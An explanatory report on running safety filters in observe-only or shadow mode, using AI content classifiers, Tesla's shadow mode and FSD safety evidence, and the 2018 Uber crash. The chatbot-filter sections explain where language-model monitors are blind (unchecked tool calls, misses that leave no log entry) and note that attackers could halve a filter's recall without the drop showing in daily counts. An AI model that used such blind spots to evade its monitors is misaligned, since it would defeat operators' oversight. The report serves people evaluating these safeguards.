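# Running AI safety filters without enforcement, and what their logs show about harm

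## Safety filters, their logs and the ways to run them without enforcement

A safety filter is an automated check that scores an input, an output or a planned action and can block it, warn someone about it or let it pass. Chatbot operators use filters to catch requests for help with weapons or fraud. Carmakers build similar checks into automatic braking software, and hospitals use similar alarms that score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

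An operator can also run a filter with enforcement off. The filter scores live traffic and logs the items it would have stopped, but lets everything through. This allows the operator to find misfires before they affect anyone. A filter that misfires does damage of its own, for example by refusing a nurse's question about overdoses or braking hard on an empty motorway. Companies often also use the log as evidence of safety, which requires facts that a log of triggers doesn't contain. Some argue that there is little danger because the filter hardly ever fired, and others that the filter must be catching something harmful because it fired thousands of times.

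### From input to action

A language model's safety filter is usually a classifier, a separate model trained to sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes how Azure, the company's cloud service, runs several classifiers together. They rate each prompt and answer for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the score in each category is one of four severity levels: safe, low, medium or high. The operator sets a threshold, and a prompt or answer whose score reaches it is a trigger, even if the filter doesn't act on it. Enforcement means acting on the trigger, for example by refusing to answer. Azure's default threshold is medium, so the filter blocks text rated medium or high and allows text rated low.

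A filter's placement matters as much as its threshold. For agents, which are models that can use software tools, Microsoft lists four places to put a check: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's reply, and the final output. An operator can check some and skip others. In one of Microsoft's examples, the filter checks an agent's input and output for violence but not its tool calls. The log of that deployment would show no violent tool calls even if there were some, because no classifier scored them.

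Products also differ in what their scores measure. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Its score, described in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, is the classifier's confidence (none, low, medium or high), whereas Azure's score is the severity of the content. The settings also run in opposite directions. Bedrock's strictest "filter strength" is HIGH, which blocks content even when confidence is low. Azure's strictest threshold is low, because it flags everything from low severity upwards. Microsoft's newer guide seems to get this backwards, labelling the low threshold "least restrictive". A trigger count from a filter "set to high" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which company's filter it was.

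A log entry needs six things for a trigger to be useful later: the input, the score, the threshold in force, the filter version, the time and the action taken. Commercial products supply some of these. The sample record in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* has the type VIOLENCE, "detected" true, confidence LOW, filter strength HIGH and action NONE. This means the classifier detected violence with low confidence and the filter was strict enough to block the text, but the operator had set it to take no action. The sample doesn't include the text, time or version, so an operator who wants those must store them alongside the record. Model Armor, Google's equivalent product, can log more. According to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*, its entries include the prompt, the response, the evaluation results and some metadata, and the operator can attach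 an identifier that links the entry to records of the same request elsewhere in the system.

The filter version is the easiest of the six to forget. If the vendor retrains the classifier on Tuesday and triggers double on Wednesday, nobody can tell without the version whether the new filter or drift caused the increase. Drift is a change over time in the traffic or the data that alters how well a filter works.

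None of these entries includes a label. A label records whether the item really was harmful, as judged by a person or another model, or as shown by a later event. The filter's score is an estimate of the label, which someone has to produce separately.

### Who is exposed to what

There are several ways to observe a filter or a new model in operation before trusting it. They produce logs that look similar, but differ in what they expose people to.

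In *shadow mode*, a filter or model runs on live inputs, and its output is recorded but affects nothing. AWS offers this for machine-learning models generally. According to its *Shadow tests*, the service copies live requests to the new model as they arrive, returns only the current model's responses to the application, and either logs or discards the new model's. Users still get the old system, including any faults it already had. Engineers have to make sure the new model affects nothing, and they can fail to. Google engineers call the copying "teeing", and Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that if the two versions share a cache (a store of recent results), the duplicate traffic fills the cache and makes the new version look faster than it is.

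*Observe-only mode* is a setting on a filter already installed in the live system. The filter logs its triggers but lets everything through to users. If there was no filter before, users are no more exposed than they were, but if the operator switches off a working filter's blocking to test a new threshold, everyone it used to protect goes unprotected for the length of the test. The operator can avoid this by leaving the old filter enforcing and running the new one in shadow beside it. Observe-only mode may also slow responses slightly. Microsoft puts the delay at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each place a check runs, and users presumably wait even when the filter can't block, since the classifier still has to run.

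Hospitals use a version of shadow mode that most researchers call a *silent trial*. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists the names "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". The model makes predictions about current patients, but the people treating those patients don't see the predictions. Patients therefore get ordinary care, even when the model is right about something their doctors missed. Because a hidden prediction can't change anyone's treatment, a silent trial can't show that the model improves outcomes. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for the narrower purpose of checking how the model behaves under local conditions that differ from its training data, using a readily available measure that tracks the outcome of interest.

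The name "silent trial" doesn't guarantee much about the method. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, kept 75, and found that they varied widely in their terminology, their descriptions of the trial and their reasons for running one. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, called the lack of formal guidelines for these trials concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

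In *replay*, an operator stores live requests and later feeds them to a new system to see what it would have done. AWS describes an offline arrangement of this sort, in which a monitoring tool saves the current model's requests and responses to a file. Replay exposes nobody to the new system's output because the exchanges are already over, though using people's old conversations as test material raises a separate privacy issue. The weakness of replay is that it can't show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the system acted differently. For example, the fifth message in a recorded conversation is a reply to the old model's fourth, and the user might have typed something else or given up if the new model had been there.

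A *canary release* gives a new version to a small share of real users first and compares them with everyone else. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google defines the practice as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it. Because some people use the new version, faults included, a canary is the only one of these arrangements in which that version can harm its users, and the only one that can directly reveal such harm.

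In Google's worked example, a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of traffic. This raises the overall error rate by only 1 percentage point, which an engineer watching the whole service might mistake for ordinary noise. The fault is obvious when the figures are split by version. Google also advises against giving everyone the new version and comparing this week with last week, because traffic changes over time, for example at weekends. Similarly, if a safety filter triggers less often after its threshold is changed, the drop may only reflect how people use the service at the weekend.

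### Logging without blocking as a product setting

Running a safety filter without enforcement doesn't require a research team, since the three big cloud companies now sell AI filters with a setting for it. The idea is older than language models. The email standard DMARC has a "none" policy that reports suspicious mail without stopping it, and web browsers support a report-only mode for Content Security Policy, which normally restricts what a page may load.

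Amazon Bedrock's setting for running filters without enforcement is called detect mode. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) presented it as a way to preview what a set of policies would do before an operator deploys them. AWS recommends that the operator set the action to NONE, review what the filter detects, lower the filter strength if it flags text that should pass, test again, and change the action to block once the results look right.

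AWS also lists, among the benefits of detect mode, that operators can analyse "any false positives or negatives". Operators can find false positives by reading through the items that triggered the filter. False negatives are harmful items the filter missed, and their log records show no detection, just like the records of harmless items. To find them, an operator has to send in prompts already known to be harmful or read through traffic that the filter passed.

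Microsoft's version, "Annotate only", disables blocking and returns the classifier's findings to the application. Customers need Microsoft's approval to stop the filter from blocking violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft's guide to the older "classic" portal adds that only "managed customers" may apply and that nobody can currently become one. Customers don't need this approval to choose between annotating and blocking for Prompt Shields, the classifier for jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to break its rules). In the newer guardrails, Microsoft offers the plain "Annotate" action for models but not for agents. The only action available for agents is "Annotate and block", so an operator can't use that setting to watch a filter on an agent's tool calls without also letting it block them.

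Azure's annotations also record the filter's finding separately from whether the content was "filtered", and Microsoft can return them even for severity levels that the filter isn't blocking. For example, under the default threshold, an item of low severity is marked low, with "filtered" set to false. An ordinary deployment with enforcement fully on can therefore work as an observe-only filter for everything beneath its threshold.

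Google's Model Armor can be set to "Inspect only" or "Inspect and block violations". Blocking is the default for templates, in which operators define their filters. Logging is a separate setting, which Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* tells operators to enable if they want a record of prompts, responses and detector results. An operator who chose "Inspect only" without enabling logging would remove the protection and have no prompts or responses to study afterwards.

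### From a trigger to an injury

Suppose a chatbot's filter flags a request to write an email that claims to be from a bank's fraud department. At least five things have to happen before anyone loses money because of that request.

1. The filter fires.
2. The request really does break the operator's policy. The person asking might work for the bank and want the email for a staff training exercise.
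3. Someone receives the harmful content. Even with the filter in observe-only mode, the model may refuse by its own training, and then there is no email.
4. Someone acts on it, in this case by sending the email out.
5. Someone comes to harm: a recipient believes the email and hands over their savings.

A log of triggers records only the first step. A reviewer can check the next two by reading the prompt to judge whether it broke the policy and, if the operator also logged the response, reading that to see whether the model complied. The last two steps take place outside the software, so evidence about them has to come from police reports, hospital records, court cases or the people involved.

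The number of triggers is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of people hurt. Cases that trigger the filter can drop out at a later step without hurting anyone, and a harmful item that the filter misses can go through steps 2 to 5 without leaving a trigger.

### What a count of triggers is made of

Most of the confusion about filter logs is over the first two steps, where the arithmetic is short. From here on, "harmful" means harmful by a stated definition, such as breaking the operator's policy, whether or not anyone was hurt.

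*Prevalence*, written π, is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful. *Recall*, r, is the share of truly harmful items that trigger the filter. The *false positive rate*, a, is the share of harmless items that trigger it. *Precision* is the share of triggering items that are truly harmful. People often confuse the last two. A filter can have a tiny false positive rate and still be wrong most of the times it fires, because the false positive rate is a fraction of harmless items, while precision is a fraction of triggering items.

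The *flag rate*, f, is the share of all traffic that triggers the filter, and it is the one quantity an operator can read straight off a log, given a count of total traffic. Every trigger comes either from a harmful item or from a harmless one. Harmful items make up π of the traffic and a fraction r of them trigger; harmless items make up the remaining 1 − π and a fraction a of them trigger. So

f = πr + (1 − π)a

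and precision is the first term divided by the whole, πr / f.

Take a chatbot that handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, or one harmless exchange in two thousand. By most standards that's a good filter. A day's traffic then divides up like this, with small roundings:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
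| Filter fires | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Filter doesn't fire | 10 | 999,400 | 999,410 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter fires about 590 times and is correct 90 times, a precision of 15%. Precision is low because there are so many harmless exchanges that the filter can flag by mistake. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate to about 0.009%.

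If a filter that caught no harm but had the same false positive rate replaced this one, it would still fire about 500 times a day. Its log would have roughly 85% as many entries as the good filter's, and someone who saw only the daily totals would have no particular reason to be alarmed.

Less drastic failures are even harder to detect. If attackers found a trick that halved the filter's recall to 45%, the daily count would drop from 590 to 545. Even if triggers arrived independently of one another, the count would typically vary by about 24 a day by chance, so a drop of 45 is less than two standard deviations and could easily be mistaken for normal variation. If the number of harmful exchanges doubled to 200, the count would rise to 680. But it would also rise to 680 if the number of harmful exchanges stayed the same and the false positive rate rose from 0.05% to 0.059%, for example because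 a popular new crime series had people asking about poisons.

The identity is a single equation with three unknowns on the right, so different combinations of values can produce the same flag rate. A rate of 590 per million fits the example, but it also fits a day with no harm and a slightly higher false positive rate, or a day with 500 harmful exchanges and a recall of 18%, in which the filter caught 90 and missed 410.

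If reviewers label all 590 triggers and find that 90 are truly harmful, the operator knows the filter's precision and can estimate its false positive rate very well, since nearly all the traffic is harmless. But the reviewers would find the same 90 whether the filter had missed 10 harmful exchanges or 410, so these labels determine only the product πr, not the prevalence π or the recall r separately. Estimating each one requires labels on a random sample that includes exchanges the filter passed, which is roughly how Meta estimates prevalence on its platforms.

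### When nothing turns up

When harm is rare, a random sample often contains none. This doesn't show that the rate is zero, but it does suggest an upper limit on the rate, which a standard shortcut can estimate.

If a reviewer reads n exchanges chosen at random and finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The upper bound is the rate p at which the reviewer would have only a 5% chance of finding no harm. If the exchanges are independent, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

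In the running example, a reviewer who reads 3,000 random exchanges has about a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones, even though 100 occur every day. The rule then gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, which is ten times the true figure. Canaries have the same limit. A canary that covers 5% of the traffic handles 50,000 exchanges a day, and a day without a serious failure is still consistent with up to 60 a day at full release.

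The rule of three has two conditions that people tend to skip. The first is that the trials must be independent. Ten thousand exchanges from forty users don't meet it, especially if the concern is one determined attacker who hasn't used the system yet. The second is that reviewers must be able to recognise the events they are counting. If they recognise only half of the harmful exchanges they read, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The same correction applies to filters, so a filter with a known recall of 90% that flags nothing in n exchanges gives a bound of about 3.3/n. If nobody has measured the filter's recall, the absence of flags gives no bound, however large n is.

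## Tesla's shadow mode in customers' cars

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it built from then on would carry the hardware for full self-driving, although the software wasn't ready to drive. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reports that the software would meanwhile run in shadow mode and log when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped to persuade regulators with a statistically significant amount of this data, and Tesla would let the software act only after that.

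About a year later Tesla described the arrangement to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. California requires companies that test autonomous cars on its roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a human has to take over. In its letter for the 2017 reporting year, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla reported none because it hadn't tested any cars there in autonomous mode. It said that in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". According to Tesla, this let it compare the features over billions of miles with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system, and with how people drive.

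### From the driver's foot to an upload

To decide whether to brake, for example, the software processes the camera images and plans an action, which the car doesn't carry out. Meanwhile, the car records how the driver uses the pedals and steering wheel. If the driver's action differs from the planned one by more than some margin, that counts as a disagreement. The margin is necessary because drivers differ in when and how hard they brake.

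The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot shadow mode autonomous regulations* (2016) describes the aim as collecting the software's false positives and false negatives. With the driver's action as the label, the four possible cases are:

| | Driver brakes | Driver doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Software would brake | Agreement | Disagreement, counted as a false positive |
| Software wouldn't brake | Disagreement, counted as a false negative | Agreement |

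A car can't send all its video to Tesla, so by 2021 Tesla's engineers had written more than 200 rules for choosing which events to upload. (Tesla calls these rules "triggers", a word that has another meaning in this report.) TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) gives examples including a mismatch between camera and radar, the entrance to a tunnel, and a car with objects on its roof. 42HOW points out that some of these rules have nothing to do with the driver's behaviour. A Tesla patent application quoted by Electrek describes a learned version, in which a small classifier scores the network's intermediate results and the score determines whether the car transmits the sensor data.

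The car uploads the selected recordings, called snapshots, once it has Wi-Fi, although it also tries to send snapshots of crashes over its mobile connection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*, cars built since mid-2017 also log every trip, including the route, speeds, road types and any use of Autopilot. The trip logs give Tesla the denominator for calculating rates, the total distance driven, which the snapshots alone can't provide.

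Tesla uses much of this material for training. *Dynamically Typed* explains that labels for the images come from human annotators, radar readings and networks too large to run in a car, and that engineers then retrain the model and put it back into the fleet to run silently. A contributor to *Sure about that?*, a discussion on a Tesla owners' forum, noticed that Tesla's account of shadow mode in 2019 was quite different from Musk's in 2016. In the 2019 account, the network predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in, and the system then checks whether it did. This outcome is a much better label than the driver's opinion, because a prediction that doesn't match it is definitely an error.

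### Where the comparison breaks down

Drivers are often wrong, so the software isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them. If the software would have slowed for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, but the driver didn't notice and went past at full speed, the comparison counts a false positive even though the software was right. Software that keeps to the speed limit will also regularly disagree with a driver who habitually speeds. A higher rate of agreement after an update could therefore mean that the software has become safer or that it has picked up drivers' bad habits.

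Disagreement is still a good way to decide which cases a person should review. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman (2019) had a person settle cases on which two AI systems disagreed. In an image-recognition test, this cut the share of images for which the right answer wasn't among the top five guesses from 8.0% to 2.8%. He also applied the method to Tesla's Autopilot and a second steering system. The improvement depends on someone examining the disputed cases and judging them correctly, which isn't part of simply counting disagreements.

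A harder problem is that the recording becomes uninformative soon after the software and the driver choose different actions. Suppose that at 100 km/h the software would have braked at 3 m/s² for two seconds and the driver didn't brake at all. With the software in control, the car would have ended those two seconds 6 metres further back and about 22 km/h slower. The driver behind might have slowed down too, or might have run into it. The recording doesn't show which, because the car never braked. Engineers can simulate the missing seconds, but they have to assume how the other driver would have reacted. This is less of a problem when they replay the last moments before a real crash, such as the fatal Uber crash in the next section, because other people have little time to behave differently.

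Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Software that let the car drift 10 cm to the left every second would use up a metre of spare lane in ten seconds. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car centred and each new plan starts from the driver's position. The log would therefore contain only a series of 10 cm differences, probably too small for any rule to select.

Finally, shadow mode can miss hazards that neither the driver nor the software notices. If a child is about to run out from behind a van and neither reacts, their actions match, so nothing gets uploaded unless the car hits the child or some other rule applies. To find these hazards, Tesla would need people to review a random sample of ordinary driving, just as finding a filter's misses requires people to review a random sample of what it didn't flag.

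### Proof by mileage

Fatal crashes are also rare, which made it harder for Musk to convince regulators with statistics, as he hoped to do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The figure again comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

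That assumes nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires roughly 96 deaths, so the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Shadow miles count towards neither figure. The software isn't driving, so it can't kill anyone however bad it is.

Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches and stays responsible. Customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it switched on, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators. But a person was supervising throughout, so those miles measure the combined performance of the software and the driver. RAND's calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, whereas Tesla keeps replacing its software. The dashboard's European test data alone span versions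 13 and 14.

### Hard braking as a stand-in for crashes

Crashes are rare, so engineers often count more common events that they expect to correlate with crashes. These *surrogate safety measures* include hard braking, sharp cornering and near-crashes, in which someone narrowly avoids a collision. A fleet can record thousands of these events in the time it takes to have one serious crash.

Research on human drivers gives the idea some support. In a 2012 study that Tesla cites, Bruce Simons-Morton and colleagues followed 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. Those who braked, accelerated and cornered hard more often also had more crashes and near-crashes, with a correlation of 0.60. In 2010, Feng Guo and colleagues compared crashes with near-crashes in data from an earlier study of 100 instrumented cars. Crashes and near-crashes tended to rise and fall together, though near-crashes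 gave lower estimates of how much a behaviour added to the risk.

These results are about human drivers, who may brake hard because they were looking at their phones. Software can fail in other ways, such as by not detecting an obstacle and hitting it without braking.

Tesla's main surrogate for crashes is the activation of automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent. Tesla justifies this choice by citing studies in which cars with emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes. Those studies are good evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes, but they don't establish that a car is safer if its emergency brakes activate less often. Emergency braking and FSD also both rely on the car's cameras, so both may fail to respond to an obstacle that the cameras miss.

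The dashboard allows a rough check because it gives rates of both emergency braking and crashes for the same roads in North America in 2025. The table shows the reductions Tesla reports with FSD on, compared with people driving Teslas with emergency braking and similar features.

| Road type | Emergency braking | Crashes that set off airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73% lower | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through road) | 80% lower | 69% lower |
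| Urban collector (busy local road) | 81% lower | 50% lower |
| Local access (residential street) | 84% lower | 40% lower |

Emergency braking and serious crashes both fall with FSD on all four road types, but emergency braking falls more on each, so using it as a surrogate for serious crashes overstates the benefit. It would also mislead readers about where FSD helps most, because residential streets have the largest fall in emergency braking but the smallest fall in serious crashes, as measured by airbag deployments.

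Horn use is an even weaker surrogate. In Europe, Tesla compared customers driving by hand with its own test drivers, whom it trains to use FSD with as little human input as possible. The test drivers sounded the horn 80 to 87% less often, but a lower rate would be expected because a person has to press the horn.

### The evidence for European approval

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation lets a country approve technology that doesn't fit the existing rules if the maker can show that it is at least as safe. Among other things, Tesla has asked for permission for FSD to start manoeuvres itself without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, and sometimes to exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to match surrounding traffic.

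The dashboard's eight studies compare driving with FSD on to driving by hand, or test FSD directly. None uses shadow mode in the way Musk described in 2016. The largest study covers 1.9 billion miles of FSD driving in North America between January and October 2025. Tesla counts a crash as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint, and doesn't report deaths separately. If FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash against FSD. This is sensible, because otherwise the crash would count against a driver who grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

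On highways, FSD had 142 major crashes in 1,206 million miles, or 0.118 per million, against 0.213 for people driving Teslas with active safety features. The table above gives the reductions on other roads. Tesla also compares FSD with its early cars that lack those features and reports reductions of 71 to 90%, but those cars' much greater age and different equipment may explain part of the gap. People driving newer Teslas by hand on European highways had 0.117 major crashes per million miles, almost the same rate as FSD in North America.

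Tesla admits that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. It calls the results "observational associations" and accepts that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. If a tenth of manual miles were in conditions four times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers never used FSD in them, the overall manual crash rate would be 30% higher than the rate in ordinary conditions. FSD would then look 23% safer even if it were no safer than manual driving in the same conditions. An effect of that size couldn't account for the 69% reduction on arterial roads, but it could account for much of the 40% reduction on residential streets.

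The comparison groups also differ because the FSD figures come only from cars with Tesla's newest computer and from owners who chose to use the feature. Tesla's study of lane changes partly corrects for this by comparing FSD only with manual driving in the same kind of car, by owners who had also enabled FSD. It reports 99% fewer minor highway collisions during lane changes with FSD. Minor highway collisions overall were only 52% lower, which suggests that people and software change lanes in different situations.

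The direct tests in Europe are weaker evidence of FSD's safety than their size suggests. Tesla's staff drove about 1 million miles there with FSD and had no collisions that the company attributed to the software. Over the same distance and mix of roads, European customers driving newer Teslas by hand would be expected to have about one collision, major or minor, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. Tesla's staff also drove almost 2 million miles by hand without a collision.

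Tesla scored about 233,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and similar features on fixed routes through six cities, and reported no safety-critical events. Safety drivers took over in about 2,270 of these encounters, including 846 at traffic lights. Here too, nobody knows how many of the takeovers prevented a bad outcome.

The most relevant figures come from European customers. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million km with FSD and 627 in 1,296 million km of manual driving, which makes the FSD rate 4.1 times lower. Road mix explains part of the difference, because 64% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 45% of the manual distance. Weighting the manual rates to match FSD's road mix lowers the ratio to about 3.4. With only 12 FSD collisions, the 95% range is roughly 2 to 6.5. The difference is still substantial,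 but this comparison also doesn't account for weather, traffic or time of day.

A better design would offer FSD free to a random half of willing owners and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was on. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD would then not bias the comparison.

### Criticism and the coming vote

In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading American safety figures. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, said in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) that Tesla should "give the data to a university" for independent verification. EVXL objected in *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) that American numbers don't describe the European version of the software. The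 Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved the European version, has also said the American and European versions aren't comparable. This weakens the dashboard's largest study, because all of its FSD crash data are American.

In the dashboard, Tesla argues that sorting the figures by road type captures much of the difference in driving conditions, and that the fixed routes covered varied weather and times of day. The later figures from European customers partly address the objection about American data. Tesla also argues that if FSD reduces crashes, delaying approval leads to avoidable deaths. That follows, but whether FSD reduces crashes is disputed.

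RDW's own data experts re-ran Tesla's statistical analysis, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, and RDW compared FSD with recent Teslas without the system, which is a fairer baseline than old cars. Re-running an analysis can expose mistakes in it, but can't supply weather or traffic data that Tesla never included. ETSC said in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that RDW's claim of a road safety benefit was hard to reconcile with the current evidence.

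The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026. Prior (2026) reported in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that 12 countries had done so by late November, most recently Italy. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. France and Sweden have withheld support because the system can exceed speed limits. Germany raised similar concerns and called the system's name misleading, but favours a quick decision. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

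Tesla's evidence on speeding doesn't fully answer the objection. Tesla examined 708 samples in which FSD was exceeding the detected limit, and found that in 98% of the higher-speed cases the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. But it selected only moments with another vehicle nearby, so the study can't show how fast FSD goes on an empty road. Tesla agreed in September that the system could exceed limits by up to 10%. The Belgian group Johanna.be has since recorded speeds up to 50% over the limit, according to Prior.

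The EU committee of member states that decides on vehicle approvals postponed a vote from 1 December to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, described a vote at that meeting as only a possibility.

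## The Uber test-car death of 2018, where braking was held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and computers. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

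The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's recordings. The timeline below comes from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
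| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; new class: unknown object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New class: vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The class switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New class: bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | New class: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | New class: bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
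| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | Impact |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alert for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It predicted by default that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

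### Two braking systems

Accounts of the crash often merge two facts about the brakes. The first is that City Safety, Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking system, switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. City Safety therefore detected nothing that night and left no record of what it would have done.

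The second concerns Uber's own software, which detected and recorded an emergency but was designed to wait before responding. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules. An emergency was a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate engineers call jerk). The software then began what Uber called *action suppression*. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

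If the hazard was still there after the wait and the permitted braking could prevent a collision, the car braked up to the limit. If the permitted braking couldn't prevent one, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and didn't brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact. But an emergency was by definition one that the permitted braking couldn't prevent, so waiting could help only if the alarm was false, the hazard moved or the operator stepped in. At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in a second.

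NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, said that Uber didn't enable emergency braking under computer control and that the system wasn't designed to alert the operator. The final report also described the one-second rule and the alert, which came too late to help.

It's less clear how much harm the suppression itself did. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. On a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked at once within Uber's limits, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With the looser jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, which is much less dangerous. The software needed to recognise the hazard sooner to avoid the collision.

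### The case for waiting

Uber told NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms would make the car perform "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) describes false activations causing needless harsh braking in city buses. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

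Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, reported that the decision to turn off emergency braking was also meant, in part, to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for around April. They based this on interviews with Uber employees and on internal documents.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected that Uber had removed other protections too. City Safety was off, the software wouldn't brake hard to soften an impact, and there was only one person in the car.

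### The operator as the fallback

Uber relied on the car's operator to make it safe to hold back braking. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to intervene. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and noted the software's errors. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who logged events on a tablet.

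On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards that spot. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it, which the NTSB concluded was too late to avoid the collision.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that one would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. But it estimated that an operator who saw her as the car came out of the curve had to be braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds. That deadline fell about 0.8 seconds before the software detected an emergency, so the fallback depended on the operator noticing the danger first. An alert when the software began suppressing braking would have given the operator at most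 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and act.

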